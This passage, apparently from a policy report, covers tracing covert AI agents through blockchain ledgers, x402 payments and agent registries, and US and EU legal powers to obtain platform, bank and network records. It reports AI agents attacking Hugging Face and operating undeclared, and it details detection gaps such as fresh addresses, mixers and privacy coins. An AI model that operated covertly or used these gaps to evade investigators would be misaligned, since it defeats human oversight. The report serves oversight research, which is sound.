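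A single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses. The payer needs the key to each one, so investigators assume that all the addresses have the same owner. They also look for the payer's change. Bitcoin received in one payment has to be spent whole, so someone who uses 1 bitcoin for a purchase of 0.3 gets about 0.7 back, often at a new address. The ledger doesn't mark which part of a payment is change, so investigators have to guess.

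Both methods make mistakes. When several people combine their payments in one transaction, the first method can mistake them for one owner. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that this method finds over 69% of a wallet's addresses, but the figure covers only wallets that don't store the whole ledger and doesn't measure how often the method groups strangers together. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) notes that researchers lacked confirmed examples for measuring the accuracy of each rule for identifying change.

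On Ethereum, an address works more like a bank account, and an ordinary payment comes from only one address. Investigators therefore rely on weaker links, such as a shared source of funds or similar timing. The best is usually a reused deposit address. *Tutela* (2022) says that a cryptocurrency exchange typically gives each customer a deposit address and forwards whatever arrives to its own main address. Software can find deposit addresses by looking for money that moves on to an exchange quickly and almost in full.

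Suppose an investigator suspects that five Ethereum addresses, A to E, belong to one agent program. At 14:00, A sends 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) to another address, X. At 14:06, X forwards 1.999 ether to an exchange. If the software allows a difference of up to 0.01 ether and one hour, it labels X as a deposit address. The investigator then compares the other four addresses with A:

| Address | What the ledger shows | Link to A | Innocent explanation |
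|---|---|---|---|
| B | It also sends money to X | Strong | A and B both owe money to X's owner |
| C | Its first money came from A | Moderate | A paid a supplier |
| D | Its first money came from the same exchange | Very weak | The exchange has many customers |
| E | It is active at the same hours as A | Very weak | E is somebody else's trading bot |

From the ledger alone, the investigator would group A with B and treat C as a lead. The exchange can add a lot because it has checked its customers' identities. If it reports that the customer behind X also withdrew the money that went to D, the investigator can add D to the group, although the ledger contained almost no evidence for including it. But if X belongs to a web-hosting company, A and B may be two of that company's customers, and the investigator no longer has good reason to group them.

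### Telling an agent from a trading bot

Trading programs have run around the clock at machine speed for years, so neither constant activity nor speed suggests that an AI agent controls a wallet. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) sorts financial bots into seven categories and 24 subcategories. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) compares ordinary users, Sybil accounts and MEV bots, which profit from the order in which transactions enter the ledger. Timing barely distinguished the Sybil accounts from the MEV bots.

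An unusual transaction pattern also does little to show that an agent controls a wallet. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) grouped 200 bot addresses on the Solana blockchain by how they carried out transactions, and 42 of them fitted none of the four groups it found.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) describes the largest attempt to classify "AI agent" wallets, a system deployed by Korolev's company, the vendor AIDECISIONS. The system uses 25 features of each address, such as how many others it deals with, together with the network of transactions around it. When set to flag 0.1% of Ethereum addresses as agents, it flagged 78.5% of 10,007 known examples.

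However, those examples were mostly MEV bots and programs that route trades or manage pooled funds, so the system mainly detects older kinds of automation. The 0.1% setting produces about 323,000 flags. The known examples make up 2.4% of these, and nobody knows how many of the rest are correct. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because the company has kept the trained model and its data private.

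A project that publishes its agent's wallet address may still be unable to prove that the agent controls the wallet. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started with more than 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects and examined ten investment projects closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Four had public addresses, but the researchers could not tell whether software had made the trades or a person had approved each one.

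The limits an owner sets on a wallet could be a better clue. A plain private key gives whoever holds it full control, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) considers a poor fit for agents. It recommends spending caps, time limits and lists of approved recipients, some of which can be visible on the ledger. If a wallet lets a second key spend $50 a day, the owner has probably delegated that spending, but the delegate could be an agent, an employee or a simple subscription program.

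### What an x402 payment records

x402 is a payment standard that lets software pay for individual web requests, usually in USDC, a stablecoin meant to be worth one US dollar. As *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) explains, a purchase has four main steps:

1. The agent requests some data, and the seller's server replies with the web's "Payment Required" code, a price and an address.
2. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends it with a second request.
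3. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that submits the payment to the ledger.
4. Once the facilitator confirms the payment, the server sends the data.

For an x402 payment in USDC, the ledger shows the buyer's address, the seller's address, the amount, and an event indicating that the buyer authorised the transfer. It doesn't show what the buyer received, whether the buyer was an AI agent, or that the payment used x402, and other authorised USDC transfers look the same.

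*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted only authorised transfers that came through known facilitators. On Base, one of the two main blockchains for x402, it found 136.7 million payments between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total and about 32 cents each on average. A looser count for Solana added 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million.

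Much of this traffic was artificial or at least did not involve independent buyers and sellers. Ling and colleagues traced where each buyer's money came from and where the seller sent it, then sorted the Base payments into three groups:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an address pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
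| Internal: buyer and seller belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no known link between buyer and seller | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. Some internal payments might still reflect real business, such as a platform keeping accounts for its customers. Within the unattributed group, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue.

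Fake payments cost little because the facilitator covers the ledger's transaction fee, and they can raise a service's place in public rankings that favor high transaction counts. Volume fell sharply when the largest facilitator started charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, though some of the groups were also winding down that month. Base averaged about 145,500 payments a day in the first half of 2026, roughly a tenth of the earlier peaks.

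These findings weaken shared funding as evidence of a hidden program. Platforms that provide agent wallets often fill all their customers' wallets from one account, so wallets with the same funder may each have a different operator. Ling and colleagues learned more by tracing where the money went afterwards, since a genuine seller has no reason to send its income back to the buyers' funder. That test detects fake commerce, but it would miss a covert program that really bought data from strangers.

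Timing helped somewhat to separate customers of the listed services from payers in the fictitious group. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each regular payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for the customers and 0.08 for the fictitious group, and the AUROC for separating the two was 0.85. Agents that run errands for people probably follow those people's waking hours, so a covert program that ran all night could look more like the fake traffic than like other agents.

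### The agent registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. Its identity registry records each agent's number, the owner's address and a link to a file describing the agent's services. It can also include a payment address. A reputation registry records scores from the agent's clients, and a third registry is meant for independent checks of the agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registered agents on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain between the launch in late January 2026 and May 13. Most were placeholders, and only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one working service.

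The reputation scores were also unreliable. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated Sybil accounts, and faking a reputation typically cost less than six cents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes people inflating the number of registrations by using many wallets for one agent, perhaps to collect free tokens, or by registering many agents from one wallet.

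A payment address in the registry can help an investigator find a declared agent's purchases, but anyone can register an agent, whether or not it uses AI. Registration is voluntary, like signing web requests, so a missing registration is very weak evidence that no AI agent controls a wallet.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI agent built by the researcher Andy Ayrey that posts on X. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, its posts inspired someone else to create a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). GOAT's price rose so much that some people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

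The agent did not control its cryptocurrency holdings. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* explains that it could only produce text and memes, not create tokens or trade. It also quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent decision-making process. Arkham (2024), a blockchain analytics vendor, instead wrote that the agent created a wallet and was becoming an "active economic participant".

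The ledger could not have shown which account was right, because a payment signed by Ayrey would look exactly like one signed by his software. The address received a lot of GOAT and other tokens, but these holdings were also poor evidence of the agent's choices. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes people sending the agent tokens as cheap advertising. An analyst who read every incoming token as a purchase would have wrongly inferred that the agent had an investment strategy.

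Buyers cared a great deal about who wrote the posts. On October 21, 2024, the account made a spelling mistake that led some of them to suspect a human author. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell by nearly 60%. It partly recovered after Ayrey explained that language models make spelling mistakes too. The ledger recorded the trades but did not show who made the typo.

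### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

A later agent, Lobstar Wilde, does seem to have controlled its own wallet. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to turn this into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

Soon afterwards, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the token, about 52.4 million. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at about $442,000, while ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. The recipient sold some of the tokens for around $40,000, and the token's price later rose by about 32%.

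On the ledger, this transfer looks the same as a theft, a deliberate gift or an owner moving money to a second wallet. A tracing program might link the stranger to Pash, because the stranger's money came from the agent's wallet. The best evidence that an agent was responsible is the user's plea and the agent's public reply that it had meant to send only $4, neither of which is on the ledger. A person could have staged the exchange, but few would pay so much to do it.

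### Mixers, privacy coins and other gaps

A mixer takes deposits from many people and lets them withdraw the same amounts to new addresses, which breaks the visible link between sender and recipient. Careless users restore the link, for example by using the same address to deposit and withdraw. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) looked for people who had done this on Tornado Cash, a well-known mixer. An agent could make the same mistake, but its operator could write software that always uses a new address.

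Privacy coins such as Monero hide the parties and amounts on the ledger, so the grouping methods have much less data to use. An investigator may still see money move through an exchange into a privacy coin and similar amounts return later. Such matches are weak evidence unless the amounts or times are unusual.

Money can also move between blockchains through a bridge, a service that takes a deposit on one and pays out on another. Matching deposits to payouts by amount and time works best when few people are using the bridge. Korolev tried to link owners across blockchains automatically, but none of the 168 address pairs his system proposed crossed from one blockchain to another. His data contained hardly any links between blockchains, so the failure doesn't show that the task is impossible.

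An exchange can identify a wallet's owner only if the money passes through the exchange. In self-custody, the owner holds the private keys and no company has a customer file. An agent that earned USDC from one stranger and spent it with another might never use an exchange. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) still describes stablecoins such as USDC as useful "choke points" for compliance, because a company issues each one. The issuer can typically freeze an address but may not know who owns it.

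With x402, the seller may be more useful to an investigator than the issuer. The seller receives the signed payment in the same web request as the visitor's IP address and headers, so its server logs can connect a wallet to a hosting provider. The provider may have the customer's name, which the ledger doesn't record. An investigator who identified one wallet could use the ledger to find other sellers that wallet had paid and ask them for their logs.

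## Legal access to platform, payment and network data

Evidence about who runs an AI agent may be split among the seller it pays, the company that hosts it and the operator's bank. No US or EU law gives a body that checks compliance with AI rules a general right to collect these records. Police and regulators can obtain some of them, but many of their powers apply only when a crime is suspected, and secretly running AI agents usually isn't a crime.

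These are the main US powers over the three kinds of record:

| Record | Who may ask | What they must show | Time | Notice to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber's name, address and payment details | An agency with subpoena power | Relevance to its inquiry | Set by the subpoena | Not required |
| Other account records, such as logs | A government agency, through a court | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | No fixed period | Not required |
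| Stored messages | Criminal investigators, through a court | Probable cause, for a warrant | No fixed period | Not required |
| A person's bank records | A federal agency | Relevance to a legitimate law-enforcement inquiry | At least 10 days after notice | Usually beforehand |
| Whether a bank has dealt with a suspect | Law enforcement, through FinCEN | Credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism | Two weeks | None |
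| Live connection data | Police or prosecutors, through a court | Relevance to a criminal investigation | Up to 60 days, renewable | None |
| Live content | Police or prosecutors, through a court | Probable cause, and that other methods would fail | Up to 30 days, renewable | Usually within 90 days of the end |

### Platform records in the United States

If an investigator finds five email accounts that a hidden program's agents used to sign up for other services, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what the email provider may hand over.

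Under the U.S. Code, a subpoena is enough to obtain basic customer details, including length of service, any temporarily assigned network address, and the card or bank account used to pay. These may be all the investigator needs, because the card leads to a bank that has checked somebody's identity.

Reading the emails is much harder. The statute still allows some stored messages to be obtained by subpoena, with prior notice to the customer. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and the law firm Willkie describes a warrant as the rule for stored emails. Civil agencies generally can't get warrants. When Congress considered requiring them for all emails in 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission was the most prominent agency still relying on subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. A civil AI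 inspectorate would have the same problem, so it would probably have to demand the messages from the account holder, who would then know about the investigation.

Private investigators can't get the messages from the provider. EFF's *Privacy* cites a 2008 ruling that AOL could not give an insurance company the contents of two customers' emails, because the act has no exception for civil lawsuits.

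Providers have more freedom to share statistics. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains that, in the US Justice Department's view, providers may voluntarily share aggregate data that identifies no customer. An email provider could therefore tell the government how many of its accounts seem to belong to agents, which would help to estimate the missing base rate.

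The act may not cover an ordinary shop. In 2005, a federal court ruled that selling tickets online did not make the airline JetBlue a communications provider. A business outside the act can often give its server logs to an investigator voluntarily, subject to its privacy promises and state law.

### Research access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data that platforms don't publish. It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not have helped anyone studying DseWiki.

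To get access, researchers must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Access is "entirely contingent" on studying those risks, according to Tech Policy Press. A university could request data to study whether groups of agents were distorting political debate on a platform, but it would struggle to justify a request about whether one company had declared its agents. That company could also eventually read the published results.

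According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For many US companies, that is the Irish regulator. A delegated act (a more detailed set of rules) that the Commission adopted in July 2025 gives the regulator 80 working days to decide.

Regulators began assessing applications in October 2025. The European Commission reports that they had received 49 by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data. As the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, the delegated act doesn't cover [public data](); Article 40 has a separate rule for that.

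### Bank records

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 requires US federal agencies to notify a customer before using most kinds of subpoena to obtain that customer's bank records. The customer then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by post, to challenge the request in court. A judge can delay the notice if it would endanger the investigation.

However, the act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. If a company pays for its agents with company cards, a federal agency with subpoena power can ask the company's bank for the records without giving this notice. Identifying the company and its bank is harder than requesting the records.

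Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act helps law enforcement agencies find a suspect's accounts and transactions. An agency gives FinCEN the suspect's name, and FinCEN sends it to thousands of financial institutions. They have two weeks to search their current accounts, accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six months. An institution reports only that it has a match, so the agency needs a subpoena or similar order to see the records. The system could quickly find a shell company's accounts, but only if the agency already had the company's name and credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism. Section 314(b) lets banks voluntarily share information with each other to identify possible money laundering or terrorism.

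FinCEN can request information from its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, a network of more than 170 national financial intelligence units. The units share information confidentially and without a binding deadline, and a recipient needs the sender's consent before passing it on. An AI inspectorate is not a financial intelligence unit, so it would need help from one, and that unit would need a financial crime to investigate.

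### Network records

A US court can order an internet provider to record whom a customer's machines contact without recording what they send. To get this order, the government's lawyer only has to certify that the information is probably relevant to a criminal investigation. An order to intercept content requires far more evidence, and encrypted content may be unreadable. The contact records alone would provide most of what is useful for recognising agents in traffic.

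Providers may have deleted old network records. US law has no general rule requiring them to keep such records, but an agency can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order.

Suppose a hosting provider deletes its logs after 90 days, and an agency sent it a preservation request on September 4, the day the wiki researchers published their report. The logs from before June 6 would already have been gone. Those from the busiest period, after June 16, would have survived, but most of them would have been gone too if the agency had waited another month.

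In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law requiring providers to retain everyone's traffic data. It has since allowed general retention during a serious threat to national security, and targeted retention to fight serious crime. It is more lenient about records of which customer had which IP address. An investigator in Europe may therefore learn which customer had an IP address but find no record of the sites that customer visited.

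### Requests across borders

An agent's developer, host and bank may be in three different countries. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government can ask another to obtain evidence for it. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many treaties also let a country refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime there, which would be a serious obstacle if it hadn't outlawed undeclared agents.

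Two newer agreements bypass much of this process. One, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, would let investigators request subscriber details directly from a provider in another country, with a reply due within 30 days. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, an authority in one EU country can order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can demand subscriber details for any crime, but they can generally demand traffic data and content only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They normally have to inform the person whose data they obtain, though they can delay doing so. The regulation covers email services, social networks and hosting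 companies but not financial services, so authorities cannot use it to get data from banks.

### What investigators demanded from AI companies in 2026

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, US officials relied mainly on consumer-protection law, which lets them demand documents without suspecting a crime. On August 4, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any notes its agent had left for later versions of itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

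The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) also reports that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

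California went furthest. Its Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and the state sued on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue.

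The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

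A subpoena relies on the recipient to find the records and hand them over. Investigators can compare the response with traces visible from outside. California, for instance, could check whether OpenAI's disclosures account for the nearly one million shortened links that outsiders found. The lawsuit may also give the state a stronger way to get documents, because a judge can order a party to produce them.

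These inquiries all followed incidents that were already public, and the known demands went to AI companies rather than to their banks or hosting providers. If a program were undeclared, officials might not know which company to subpoena.

### Information powers in AI laws

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. If a provider withholds information or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

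Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The AI Office also launched a whistleblower tool, which may be a better way to discover a hidden program than sending its developer a questionnaire.

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026),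 a Commission spokesman had already warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also says that the duties on model providers should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exception might cover an agent that quietly does research for its own developer, but probably not one that writes to a lender's late payers.

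The duty to report serious incidents is also vague. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, and that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems.

Three US measures on reporting AI incidents all depend on developers to report themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines these incidents mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a hack that injures nobody may not count. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour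 deadline for reporting incidents. In October 2026, the Trump administration announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately.

### Three ways to give a new body access

A legislature could let a new inspectorate search other organisations' records directly. The EU already allows this in a narrow case, letting financial intelligence units search national registers of bank account holders. Direct access is fast and doesn't reveal the suspect's name to the bank. Extending it to payments, messages or browsing records would be far more intrusive.

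The second design is to send questions to the companies that hold the data, as FinCEN does under section 314(a). The inspectorate would see only the matches, and each company could object to an unreasonable question. But the companies would learn whom the inspectorate suspected, and somebody might warn the suspect. A company might also be the suspect, for example if a cloud provider runs its own agents.

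Privacy-preserving queries are the third option. In the Hugging Face case, the decisive evidence was that a credential appeared on two companies' lists. Private set intersection can find such a match without either company showing the other its full list. Software first turns each credential $x$ into a number $H(x)$. Hugging Face raises its numbers to a secret power $a$, and OpenAI raises its own to a secret power $b$. They exchange the results, and each applies its secret to the other's numbers. The order makes no difference:

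$$\left(H(x)^a\right)^b=\left(H(x)^b\right)^a$$

A credential on both lists therefore produces the same final number twice. The other credentials stay hidden because nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation to recover the secrets.

Without the secrets, either company could scramble all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses (the older, still common type) and compare the results with the other company's scrambled list to recover the original addresses.

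Private set intersection can't ensure that the parties submit honest lists, so a developer could leave incriminating credentials off its list. The method is more promising when neither party is the suspect. For example, a group of websites could compare the addresses behind suspicious visits with a hosting provider's customer records, and the inspectorate could then subpoena only the customers that matched.

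When a company shares statistics, it can add a small random number to each count so that nobody can tell whether any one customer is included. With a typical error of three, a count of 400 would still be useful for estimating a base rate. But nobody could tell a count of one from zero, so this technique can't find a single hidden program.

### How the IAEA uses outside information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can't subpoena banks or websites. It compares each country's declarations with its own inspections, satellite images, public sources and intelligence that other governments choose to share. If it finds an inconsistency, it normally lets the country explain before asking for access to a new location. In the many countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, it can usually get that access with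 24 hours' notice.

In September 2018, Israel's prime minister said that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there the following February and found uranium particles. The agency used Israel's tip to decide where to look and its own samples as evidence, so it didn't have to trust Israel.

An AI inspectorate could treat website logs and payment records in the same way, as reasons to question a developer or inspect its data centre. But it would need to act faster, because deleted logs may leave nothing behind, unlike uranium particles, which can survive a clean-up. The inspectorate should therefore ask outside companies to preserve their records before it asks the developer to explain.

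Draft treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would similarly have countries share what they learn with a new international body, which could seek clarification and carry out inspections. An open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the strictest duties now depend on what developers declare.

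### Privacy objections and safeguards

The most serious objection is that the search would identify far more innocent people than covert AI agents. The detector in the earlier base-rate example wrongly flagged about 10,000 sessions. If an agency subpoenaed the subscriber details behind every flag, thousands of people could lose their anonymity because they used a rare browser or a screen reader. Some might be journalists or dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous.

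Requiring a judge's approval would help, but judges usually hear only the government's side of requests for data. Notifying people that an agency wants their data gives innocent people a chance to object, but it could also lead a guilty operator to delete evidence. US law already allows agencies to delay this notice, which is a reasonable compromise as long as they eventually have to send it.

Another worry is that a government would use the records for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement or tracking protesters. A law can forbid this, and outside auditors can check who searched for what, but a later legislature could change the law. It is safer not to build a central database. The inspectorate can instead send questions to data holders or use private matching, which both leave the records where they are, and it can delete whatever doesn't match.

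The scope of the search probably matters more than any of these safeguards. An inspectorate could start with large developers only, as with the narrower duty on banks. It would need a tip or other specific evidence before extending its search to anyone else.
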